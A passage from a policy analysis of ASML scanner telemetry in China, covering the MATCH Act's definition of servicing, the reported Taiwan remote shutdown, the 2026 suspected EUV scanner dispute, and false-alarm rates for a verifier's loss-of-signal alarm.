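Both versions define servicing in the same words. The definition covers any servicing of equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote". Its examples include installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting, updating software or firmware, training, technical assistance and adjustments to the manufacturing process. The list includes nearly everything ASML does for a customer over the link, but not receiving data.

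Whether receiving telemetry would count as servicing probably depends on how it is used. Suppose ASML's scheduler fetches a log file every night from a scanner in Shanghai. If ASML stores the file and nobody looks at it, none of the listed examples applies. If ASML's software compares the readings with normal values and flags a failing laser, that is diagnosing in the ordinary sense, even if ASML never tells the fab. If an engineer then calls the fab to suggest a repair, ASML is plainly servicing the machine. The automated performance monitoring that Gerhardt describes falls in the middle of this range, so a strict regulator could forbid it.

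There is a good argument that reading a scanner's log to count exposed wafers for a verifier is not servicing, because it neither maintains the scanner nor helps its owner. But the list of examples is open-ended, and the US Commerce Department would be the first to interpret it. A company facing the penalties that ChinaTalk describes would want a written exemption before relying on that argument. ASML's instruction to its American staff in 2022 suggests that ASML would disconnect before asking whether the connection was allowed.

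A lawful, receive-only link would also be hard to maintain. Fabs rearrange their networks, and the software at each end needs updating. The bill would treat any update installed on the scanner as servicing. The first fault on the scanner's side could end the feed, and ASML would need a licence to fix it. PDF Solutions, which runs secureWISE, is an American company, so it would have to satisfy US regulators whatever the Dutch government allowed.

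### Changes to the bill and its status in December 2026

According to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, sponsors of the House version soon removed many of its original restrictions, including countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching machines, which carve deep features into very cold wafers. The revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days instead of 150 but keeps the same definition of servicing.

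The substitute's most important change for the connection is that it drops the policy of denying licences for servicing, which the original House bill and the Senate version both include. It still requires a licence for servicing, and it keeps a presumption of denial for exports of equipment. One clause makes the change less clear. It calls for officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean that the US and its allies must apply the same standard as each other, or that servicing must meet the same standard as exports. The first reading fits the rest of the text better, because elsewhere the substitute applies the presumption to exports and only a licence requirement to servicing.

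If officials could grant servicing licences, they could attach conditions, such as continued telemetry from the machine. A policy of denying licences would leave far less room for such a bargain.

All versions of the bill exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. The Senate version covers servicing of immersion scanners anywhere else in China, and names Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong among the companies whose facilities it would restrict. The substitute drops those two names and covers the restricted facilities of SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, as well as Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It also extends the licence requirement for servicing to key equipment across the country.

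The table compares how the rules treat the three kinds of traffic on the link. Its last column is an interpretation, because none of these texts deals with telemetry directly.

| Rule | Remote support | Software updates | Data the scanner sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of October 2022 | US persons need a licence to support advanced fabs | US persons need a licence to send them to advanced fabs | Outside the rule, unless a US person uses it to support the fab |
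| Dutch licensing, 2023 and 2024 | Needs a licence if it transfers controlled technology | Need a licence if specially designed for a listed scanner | Outside the rule |
| Japanese licensing, 2023 | Needs a licence if it transfers controlled technology | Need a licence if on the control list | Outside the rule |
| US rule of December 2024 | Little change for scanners shipped from the Netherlands | Controls extend to software keys | Outside the rule |
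| MATCH Act, Senate version | Needs a licence, which officials would normally deny | Need a licence, which officials would normally deny | Unclear, because "diagnosing" counts as servicing |
| MATCH Act, House substitute | Needs a licence | Need a licence | Unclear, for the same reason |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In July, its supporters planned to speed it up by adding it and two other chip bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By late August, the Senate's version included all three, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them in the final text (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

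The bill had not become law by early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Darroch reported on 7 December that Congress was due to vote later that month. A day later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, who considered the proposal too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill. If the bill passes, its effect on remote connections will depend heavily on whether the final text follows the Senate or the House on servicing licences.

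### Who opposes the bill

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what a Dutch company may do. Stanciuc reported in November that the Dutch foreign ministry had called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions in the US MATCH Act "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). He also planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a visit to the Gulf to lobby in Washington.

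The Dutch position is about who decides on restrictions, and it leaves room for Dutch controls on servicing. Darroch notes that in June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, partly in the hope of persuading Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. IO+ reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them on each other.

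China's embassy in Washington rejected the bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said in July that arbitrarily disrupting supply chains served nobody's interest, and urged the US to stop blocking Chinese companies (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

ASML has a large commercial interest in the outcome. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. His argument is self-interested, but it also matters for verification, because a Chinese-made scanner would have no connection to ASML.

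### Four groups of scanners in China

China's scanners differ in who services them and whether they send data to a foreign maker. ASML does not publish figures showing how many are in each group below, and the licensing rules are a poor basis for guessing.

Some scanners are serviced and connected, probably including many in the foreign-owned fabs, whose parent companies also deal with ASML elsewhere. Some Chinese-owned fabs that make older kinds of chips may also have such scanners, since they have less to hide and an idle scanner costs them money. PDF Solutions claims to connect nearly all 300-millimetre fabs. If this is accurate, they include a good number of Chinese fabs, though not necessarily the scanners in them.

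Other scanners are disconnected but still serviced by ASML engineers who come into the fab. The fab keeps these machines off outside networks or hands over only selected files. Chinese limits on sending important data abroad add to a fab's usual reasons for doing this. ASML still knows a fair amount about these scanners, but anyone who looked only at the telemetry would think they had lost all contact with the company.

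Legal cutoffs of support are easiest to document for American suppliers, which paused support for equipment installed at YMTC in 2022. That equipment was used for etching, deposition and inspection, and did not include scanners. The documented loss of ASML support is narrower, covering a period when its American employees stopped supporting Chinese customers. Some scanners in advanced Chinese fabs may since have lost software updates or remote help because ASML could not get a licence, but this is a guess based on the rules. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would cut off support for most immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs.

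The remaining scanners were never connected to a foreign maker. They include machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known scanner maker. The original House bill lists SMEE among companies "especially crucial" to Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng. Second-hand ASML machines are a borderline case because a previous owner may have connected them, but ASML can lose track of a scanner that changes owners without its help.

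A fab can disconnect a scanner in an afternoon. Reconnecting one after years without service would require the fab's cooperation, a lawful route for the data and probably a visit from ASML to check the machine's condition.

### Running a scanner without its maker

Chinese fabs already do some of ASML's work themselves or hire others to do it. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that fabs making advanced chips had been upgrading older ASML immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980i. They bought components such as wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the second-hand market, and engineers from other companies installed them.

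The wafer stage carries the wafer and positions it under the lens. A better stage improves overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lands on top of another. Overlay matters a great deal to a fab without EUV scanners, because an immersion scanner cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. The fab splits each of these patterns across several exposures that have to line up almost perfectly. With better overlay, the same scanner can make more advanced chips or waste fewer of them.

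These upgrades show that some fabs can do more than swap worn parts, but not that a fab could manage indefinitely without ASML. The supply of second-hand components is limited, and a fab that strips one scanner to repair another ends up with fewer scanners. The House substitute seems to reflect this dependence on components, because it also calls on officials to consider controls on individual ones, including light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place.

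ASML's knowledge of a machine also goes out of date when other companies service it. ASML knows how accurate an NXT:1980i was when it left the factory. After another company has replaced the stage and sensors, that figure may understate the machine's accuracy, and an estimate of what the fab can make would then be too low. Parts orders no longer indicate how much the machine is used once the fab buys its parts elsewhere. ASML may not know which software the scanner runs, whether someone has altered that software, or whether the machine is still in the building where ASML installed it.

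Even the scanner's own logs become harder to interpret. If a fab reconnected an upgraded machine after three years, ASML's software would compare its readings with those of a standard NXT:1980i, and a different sensor might produce values that look like faults or hide real ones. Entries could also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a third-party engineer replacing a disk. A verifier could resolve some of this by inspecting the machine, but would have to treat the missing years as lost.

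### What a service ban would wear down, and what it would hide

One argument for a ban on servicing is that it might gradually reduce the output of machines already in China, which a ban on sales cannot affect. Scanners need replacement parts, calibration and people who understand their faults. ASML also provides application support and process adjustments, which the bill counts as servicing and which can help a fab make more working chips from the same equipment. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that China cannot make its own advanced chips without foreign machines and parts, and probably will not be able to for years.

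Supporters also want to close gaps between countries' rules. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says the current rules hold American toolmakers to a tougher standard than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and let China use front companies to get around restrictions on named companies. A rule covering all of China would remove the need to prove which company really owns a fab.

The evidence on how much damage a ban on servicing scanners would do is mixed. In 2018, American suppliers withdrew from Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, after the US restricted exports to it, and the company's plans stalled before it reached volume production. But in August 2023, ten months after the rule on US persons, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made. Neither case is a fair test of a ban. Jinhua was still setting up its machines when it lost its suppliers,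 while SMIC had experienced staff and a running fab, and ASML could still service much of SMIC's equipment. Nobody has yet tried cutting off an established Chinese fab from both American and Dutch support.

The case against a ban includes Dassen's warning about Chinese competitors, the Dutch objection to American control, the risk of retaliation and the loss of information. A complete ban would end the engineers' visits, parts orders and machine moves through which ASML learns about fabs that send no telemetry. It would also end the remote repairs that give other fabs their best reason to keep a link open.

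These losses would come at different times. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to act, and officials can add up to 90 more. The House substitute allows 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. A fab could use those months to stock up on parts, and its scanners might then run normally long after the ban began. Both texts mention this risk in their rules on extensions. The connection, however, could close on the first day of the ban. For a time, the fab would then produce about as much as before while ASML knew far less about it.

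A made-up example shows why that matters for an agreement that caps production. Suppose a group of scanners exposes 100,000 wafers a month, and a verifier can estimate this to within 10%. The highest plausible output is then 110,000. A servicing ban reduces actual output by 15%, to 85,000, but without telemetry, engineers or parts orders, the verifier can estimate output only to within 40%. The highest plausible output rises to 119,000. With these figures, the verifier's upper estimate would fall only if the ban cut production by more than about 21%.

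A government that mainly wants China to make fewer chips would still consider the ban in this example a success, because output fell, but a verifier that had to certify compliance with a cap would be worse off. The ban looks better overall if the machines wear out quickly, or if ASML could see little to begin with. A ban hides almost nothing in a fab that already refuses both telemetry and outside engineers.

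No verifier currently receives telemetry from Chinese scanners under an agreement to limit AI chips, so a ban would remove a possible future source of evidence rather than a working inspection system. The loss would be smaller at first but could be large later, because a country might enter such an agreement with hundreds of scanners whose condition, upgrades and past use their maker could no longer confirm. A verifier also could not treat missing data as a warning, because these scanners would send none whether or not anything had changed.

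Legislators could avoid part of this trade-off by stating that receiving data does not count as servicing, or by allowing enough maintenance to keep a monitoring link working. The published texts of the MATCH Act do neither. Such an exception would have to offer the fab something in return, because allowing ASML to receive data does not oblige anyone in China to keep sending it.

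## What ASML has told governments the connection can do

ASML's access to its customers' machines has been an issue for governments at least three times since 2024. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut down EUV scanners in Taiwan. In November 2025, a Dutch book alleged that the company had offered to inform the US government about its Chinese customers. In June 2026, US officials suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China, and ASML cited its telemetry in response. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources, and ASML has made few public statements, all narrowly worded.

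### The reported shutdown of scanners in Taiwan

In a 2024 story reprinted in the Taipei Times, Bloomberg cited two unnamed people who said US officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely.

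ASML has neither confirmed nor denied this. It declined to comment on a "kill switch" to The Register, a British technology site, and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. In *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), Baazil and Koc (2025) repeat that ASML employees told Dutch officials about the switch, and add that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed it, perhaps to deter China. But Baazil and Koc both covered ASML for Bloomberg and present the finding as their own, so the book is not independent confirmation. A minister hoping to deter an invasion would also have reason to confirm the switch even if it did not exist.

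The reported mechanism is vague. The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, another reprint of the Bloomberg story, explains that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can force a shut-off remotely. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) takes this to mean a software update applied during maintenance, while noting that it isn't clear how a remote shutdown would work. At least three mechanisms would fit the description:

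- A command over the live connection. ASML can already send some authorised commands to its machines, but nobody has said publicly whether one of them stops a scanner. A command would work at once, provided the fab's gateway let it through.
- A software update that disables the scanner. Somebody has to install it, and an occupying army would hardly accept an update from Veldhoven. ASML could instead have put a dormant shutdown function into an earlier update, but something would still have to trigger it.
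- A refusal of service. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* notes that the mirror that collects the EUV light needs replacing about once a year. Without parts and engineers, a scanner would eventually stop. This method needs no connection, but it could take months.

Only the command is both remote and immediate, but whoever controls the fab's network can block it. An invader who captured a fab intact could disconnect the scanners before doing anything else. ASML would have to act before the invader took the fab, perhaps on an uncertain warning, and a mistake would halt much of the world's production of advanced chips.

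A scanner that stops by itself when it loses contact with ASML could get around this, but an accidentally cut cable outside a fab would then stop the fab's scanners too. None of the reports describes such a design.

A stopped machine could also still be studied or repaired. Baazil and Koc write that ideas for blowing up TSMC's fabs circulated in the Pentagon, which suggests that some US officials did not want to rely on a remote shutdown.

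### Why an owner would cut such a link

A shutdown function protects owners who fear an invasion, but it threatens owners against whom it might one day be used. Those owners can remove the part of the threat that depends on the network by closing the gateway. The 2024 report concerned only EUV scanners in Taiwan, but China has hundreds of ASML's DUV machines, and their owners have no easy way to check that these lack a similar function. ASML's embedded software runs to "millions of lines of code", according to the company's website (quoted in TNW, 2024).

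A fab could have good reason to disconnect even if it thought a forced shutdown through the link was unlikely. Suppose slower repairs would cost a disconnected fab €2 million a year, and a forced shutdown would cost it €1 billion. Disconnecting would be worth the expense if the fab thought the link added more than a 0.2% chance of a shutdown each year. These figures are invented, but a small chance would be enough for a wide range of figures, because a shutdown would cost so much more than slower repairs.

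Disconnecting protects a fab only partly, because a visiting engineer could still install an altered update and ASML could still withhold parts. A fab could instead keep the connection and set its gateway to block commands but allow log downloads. It would then have to trust the gateway's software, which comes from PDF Solutions, an American company.

For a verifier, when fabs disconnect may matter more than how many do. An operator that tolerated the link in calm years would have the strongest reason to cut it in a crisis, when a shutdown order seemed most likely. The verifier would then lose its data when it most needed to know what the fab was making. It could not tell from the lost signal whether the operator feared a shutdown or was hiding production.

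### The alleged offer to inform on Chinese customers

Baazil and Koc's book also alleges that ASML offered to act as Washington's "eyes and ears" in China, which bears on what the company might do with information it gets from customers. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware story, the Netherlands agreed with the US in January 2023 to stop exports of more advanced DUV scanners to China from that September. Until then, ASML was supposed to ship only a limited number of machines already under contract. The book says that ASML, then led by Peter Wennink, sold more than agreed, and then allegedly made the offer in return for continuing to service its Chinese customers.

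ASML denied this. Its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading", and denies that the company would knowingly break an agreement with any government. ASML had already told the book's authors in writing that statements in it were highly inaccurate.

Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than 100 people at the governments and companies involved, and that no important revelation rests on sources from one side only. ASML did not cooperate with the book. A columnist at the trade magazine Bits&Chips writes that Koc once admitted privately that some of his ASML stories came from deliberate leaks by the US government. This is one person's account of a private remark, and it doesn't specify which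 stories. If the "eyes and ears" story was among them, the leaker might have wanted to embarrass ASML or make Chinese customers wary of the company, but the story could still be accurate.

That month, ASML also told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that it never shares information about other companies or customers. The programme had asked about five shipments to Chinese firms with alleged links to the defence industry. Customers might find this assurance comforting, but ASML gave it to explain why it would not answer a journalist, so it doesn't show how the company would respond if a government with power over its export licences asked the same question.

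A customer that doesn't believe the allegation may still disconnect, because the expected benefit of the link is only an occasional faster repair, while it could lose its business by staying connected. The fab can see in the gateway's log which files ASML took, but not what ASML does with them afterwards. If a file helped US officials conclude that the fab was making advanced chips, the fab could lose its supply of parts and machines.

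Ending the data link would not remove all of this risk, because engineers on the factory floor can also see and hear what happens there. The allegation, as the press describes it, concerned ASML's presence as a service company, not telemetry specifically. A fab operator that distrusts ASML but still needs its engineers might therefore stop the automatic transfers, admit the engineers under escort and hand over individual log files after a fault. Repairs would continue, but a verifier would lose the regular record it wanted.

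The Chinese government might push fabs the same way. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (July 2026), China recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls. That gives ASML a reason to avoid even appearing to inform on fabs.

An agreement could make reporting to a verifier open, with a published list of the data that leaves each fab, which would be quite different from secretly informing a foreign government. But the fab's operator would still have to trust that nothing beyond the list reached Washington, and the 2025 allegation makes that harder.

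### The suspected EUV scanner in China

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised a new concern with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that an EUV scanner had reached China. Export controls have blocked such sales since the first Trump administration. TNW's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China* says the suspicion covers a machine "or parts of one".

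Senior officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment to China. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) reports that they repeatedly declined to show the evidence to Bloomberg or, apparently, to ASML. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had evidence of a complete scanner in China.

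In response, ASML told several news outlets that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". In May, before the dispute became public, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in an interview, TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, that ASML knew where all its EUV machines were. He said ASML tracked the ones customers were using, and the rest had "been dismantled and came back to us".

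ASML's more detailed defence is in an internal presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". ASML has not published it, so this account relies on Bloomberg's description as repeated in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. According to the presentation, 314 EUV systems are in operation and ASML or its customers have retired another 26, none of them in China. ASML also says in it that the scanners continuously communicate with the company, which can therefore detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connectivity problems, and that customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help.

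Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that many in the industry met the idea of a smuggled EUV scanner with scepticism and even ridicule, because the system weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration.

### What the detection claim covers

The claim is strongest for a scanner that was working in a known fab and normally sent data. To move it secretly to China, the owner would have to dismantle it, pack it into something like 250 crates, fly it out and spend months putting it back together. ASML would receive no data from it during that time, which is longer than an ordinary network fault would last, and its engineers at the original fab would notice that a machine the size of a bus was gone. With both the telemetry and the engineers as checks, it is hard to see how a fab could hide this kind of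 theft for long.

A new scanner diverted before installation would have no connection to lose, so ASML would have to rely on its shipping records and its control of transport. It is also unclear how the two counts in the presentation treat scanners in transit or under installation. Tom's Hardware mentions one unusual case, an EUV machine that SMIC bought but that remains in the Netherlands.

Telemetry can't track the 26 decommissioned machines, about 8% of the total, because a dismantled scanner sends no data. ASML says it knows where each one is, and Fouquet says they came back to the company. That may well be true, but the evidence must come from paperwork and the machines. A complete account would also include what happened to the mirrors, stages and light sources that ASML removed. Reusing old modules as spares would be sensible, so after a few years the parts of one retired scanner might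 be in several countries.

Spare parts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A scanner contains about 100,000 components, which send no data while they are in a warehouse. According to The Economist, ASML told officials that inside customers' fabs, its own engineers handle the EUV components it ships. But some people in the industry believe EUV-related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Even then, ASML's denial would be true, because it covers only what ASML itself shipped.

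The words "specially designed" narrow the denial further. Many scanner parts are general industrial goods or fit both EUV and DUV machines. When Nieuwsuur asked about the five shipments, ASML said they contained older, generic parts that needed no licence. Officials who speak of "EUV-related" components and a company that speaks of "specially designed" ones could therefore both be describing the same shipment accurately.

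China could also have an EUV machine that ASML did not build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. According to Silicon Canals' summary of that report, the team studied components from second-hand ASML systems and got restricted Nikon and Canon parts through intermediaries. The prototype had not yet made working chips. It has no connection to ASML, so even a complete and accurate record of all 340 ASML machines would not reveal it. The presentation's title is consistent with this because it refers only to an "ASML EUV System", whereas Fouquet said in May that there was "no EUV machine in China".

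### How "continuous" fits with closed fabs

The statement that EUV scanners continuously communicate with ASML seems to conflict with many chipmakers' practice of isolating their machines, but both could be true. Only a few companies own EUV scanners, and each scanner is so expensive to leave idle that its owner may accept a connection for it while isolating the machines around it. "Communicate" might also mean something as limited as sending a short status message every few minutes. Such messages would reveal almost nothing about the fab's recipes, but ASML would soon notice if they stopped. Or the presentation may describe the usual arrangement and leave out exceptions.

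The exceptions matter because ASML can only learn something from a change in a scanner's signal if the scanner normally sends one. If 300 of the 314 scanners were connected and 14 were in air-gapped rooms, ASML would know about those 14 from its engineers, parts orders and service visits. These are good sources on whether a 180-tonne machine is still there, but they aren't automatic. ASML could clear this up without exposing any customer's process by stating how many of the 314 scanners send data, how often they send it, and how long the longest gap in the past year lasted.

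The presentation is also only about EUV scanners, so it is not evidence that ASML has similar coverage of the immersion scanners in China, whose owners have more reason to distrust ASML. A cap on AI chips would have to cover those scanners too, because SMIC and others use them to make advanced chips without EUV.

### Why the telemetry did not settle the dispute

US officials have not said publicly why ASML's account failed to convince them. Part of the reason is probably that the evidence they described to Bloomberg concerned components and transport equipment, while ASML's counts and connectivity data concern complete machines. Some people briefed on the suspicion told The Economist that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which fits a case about parts better than one about a whole scanner.

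Officials may also have had other aims. The Economist reports that some people think the real issue is ASML's sales of DUV equipment and services to China, which the MATCH Act would restrict. Better telemetry would not satisfy an official who mainly objected to these lawful sales. Loizos notes that the Commerce Department had agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV scanners, though Silicon Canals points out that nothing public connects this investment to the dispute.

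The Dutch government did not settle the matter either, and it did not publicly vouch for ASML's data. An internal foreign ministry note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), refers to the claims in the Bloomberg story as "rumours". A week later, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament in a written answer that the authorities saw no cause for enforcement action at that time (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). He would not say whether the US had shared any evidence, and he declined to assess ASML's statement.

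Each side asked the other to trust information it could not examine. The US would not show its evidence, so ASML could not rebut it in detail. ASML's records come from its own servers, and a company that had broken export controls would have a strong motive to alter or omit some of them. Loizos reasonably points out that ASML would be risking an enormous business for one illegal sale. That risk makes a deliberate sale unlikely, but it would also give ASML a reason to hide a mistake.

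A distrustful government could check some of ASML's account by asking to see the scanners. A small sample would not be enough, because if one of the 340 machines were missing, inspectors who checked 34 at random would have only a 10% chance of discovering this. But EUV scanners are huge and stand in a limited number of fabs, mostly in countries friendly to the US, so inspectors could probably count them all. A full count would show where the complete machines are, but it would not account for parts.

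Raw telemetry would be less convincing than a visit, even if ASML handed over all of it. ASML writes the scanner's software and receives its data, so an official who suspected the company would have to suspect both the data the scanner sends and the data ASML passes on. If ASML reported that a scanner had vanished, US officials would believe it at once, because the admission would hurt the company. They have much less reason to believe a report that every scanner is accounted for, since a dishonest ASML would send it too.

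## How many false alarms honest outages would cause

ASML can notice when a scanner loses contact, so a verifier could use a loss-of-signal alarm, which would treat any outage longer than a set time as a reason to investigate. An outage is a period in which expected telemetry does not arrive, for any reason. The alarm is false if the outage hides no violation. Scanners lose contact for many innocent reasons, so some false alarms are certain. Their number depends on how often honest outages happen and, even more, on how long they last.

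### Honest outages, from hours to months

Planned maintenance is the most routine cause of honest outages. ASML plans it with each customer, and the work can involve switching a scanner off or restarting its computers. According to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and Twinscan Machine Uptime*, a mirror defect put an older EUV scanner out of action for 48 hours, while the more modular NXE:3400C needed only 8 to 10. The link may still stay up through much of a repair, because engineers want a scanner's data most when something is wrong.

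Changes to networks and software also break connections. MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* attributes 17% of such incidents to routine maintenance, 13% to failing hardware, 13% to wrong settings, 12% to software bugs and 11% to accidents, such as someone disconnecting a device. A fab's network differs from Facebook's but can fail in all of these ways.

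The fault may also be at ASML. On 8 November 2024, an IT failure disrupted the company's facilities around the world from the morning into the afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Was Hit by an IT Outage That Disrupted Facilities Worldwide* (2024). It affected customer support, but Bloomberg does not mention whether scanner data stopped arriving. If the data did stop, an alarm with a one-hour threshold could have gone off for every connected scanner.

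A power cut shuts down a scanner and its gateway together, and the scanner may stay off after power returns while engineers check it. Earthquakes have a similar effect. TechSpot reports that TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within 10 hours of the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, so up to 30% took longer. Another earthquake struck on 21 January 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) describes one fab as fully operational two days later and another as having no clear recovery date. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage to its fabs, but several significant aftershocks followed over the Lunar New Year holiday.

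Outages caused by cyberattacks tend to last days. The 2018 virus kept some of TSMC's machines down for about three days, and the 2020 ransomware attack on X-Fab stopped production for several days. A fab under attack may also close its outer firewall as a precaution, which would disconnect uninfected scanners along with infected ones.

Fires and explosions can close a plant for weeks. In October 2026, a gas cylinder exploded during unloading at Intel's fab in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killing two workers. The fab closed for two weeks, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). On 20 July 2026, a fire stopped a GlobalWafers plant in Novara, Italy. The company announced a partial restart eight weeks later, on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). The plant makes blank silicon wafers, not chips, but chip fabs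 use many of the same hazardous gases and chemicals.

Moving a scanner to another building causes an even longer outage. The scanner sends nothing from the day its owner unplugs it until someone reconnects it, and for an EUV machine the move can take months. ASML can also refurbish or upgrade the scanner during the move, which might lengthen the outage.

Government decisions could cause the longest honest outages. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reports that the Netherlands revoked ASML's licence to ship two immersion models to Chinese customers. That decision covered only shipments, but if ASML also lost its licences to service machines already in China, it might disconnect many scanners on the same day, with no date for reconnecting them.

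### What the available measurements cover

No public data exist on how often scanners lose their connections or for how long. ASML could work this out from its own records of failed transfers. The published figures measure related quantities, and each leaves out something a verifier would need.

SEMI E10, a chip industry standard for measuring machine reliability, divides a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap, according to SEMI. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging machine data, lists them as production, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and nonscheduled time. These states describe the machine, not its link to the supplier, so a scanner can be in production with its network cable unplugged, or in unscheduled downtime while steadily sending fault data to ASML.

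Availability figures have the same limitation. High-NA EUV scanners, the newest kind, print finer lines than other EUV machines. Their availability across all customers was 84% in July 2026, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML was aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. Over a full year, 84% would mean 58 days of downtime and 93% about 26. If scanners sent no data whenever they were down, a verifier would face weeks of missing data from every machine. The true amount of missing data is probably much lower, but nobody outside ASML and its customers can say by how much.

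The nearest figure for the network is secureWISE's average downtime of a little over eight hours a year. That average does not show how long each outage lasts. The eight hours could be a single failure, which would set off an alarm with a one-hour threshold, or a hundred five-minute interruptions, which would not.

The best stand-in data come from Facebook, where Meza et al. (2018) studied 18 months of failures (October 2016 to April 2018) in the network that links the company's data centres. They measured how often "edge nodes" lost all contact. An edge node connects a site to the long-distance network and the internet through at least three fibre links, and it fails only when planned work or cable damage cuts all of them.

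The median node failed about once every 1,710 hours, or roughly five times a year. The least reliable failed every 253 hours on average, and the most reliable every 8,025. Half of the nodes took an average of 10 hours or less to recover, and 90% averaged 71 hours or less, but the slowest averaged 608 hours, more than 25 days. Some individual outages must have been longer than these averages. Individual fibre suppliers' links had similar results, with a median repair time of 13 hours and a slowest average of 744.

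These figures cover only the long-distance part of a connection. A scanner's link can also fail at the scanner, inside the fab or at the gateway, which would add outages. But some of Facebook's sites are in remote places where connections are hard to repair, while fabs are mostly in industrial areas with good networks.

### The formula and an assumed example

The expected number of false alarms is a product of three numbers:

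false alarms a year = machines × outages per machine a year × share of outages longer than the threshold

The threshold is how long an outage can last before the verifier raises an alarm. Suppose the verifier watches the 314 EUV scanners that ASML counts as in operation. This example assumes that all 314 are connected, and every other number in it is also an assumption. Each scanner has four honest outages a year, for a total of 1,256. Of these, 95% are short, averaging 6 hours, and 5% are long, averaging 120 hours.

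Durations vary around these averages. The example assumes that they follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of an outage lasting longer than t hours is e^(−t/m), where m is the average and e is about 2.718. Combining the two groups gives:

share longer than t hours = 0.95 × e^(−t/6) + 0.05 × e^(−t/120)

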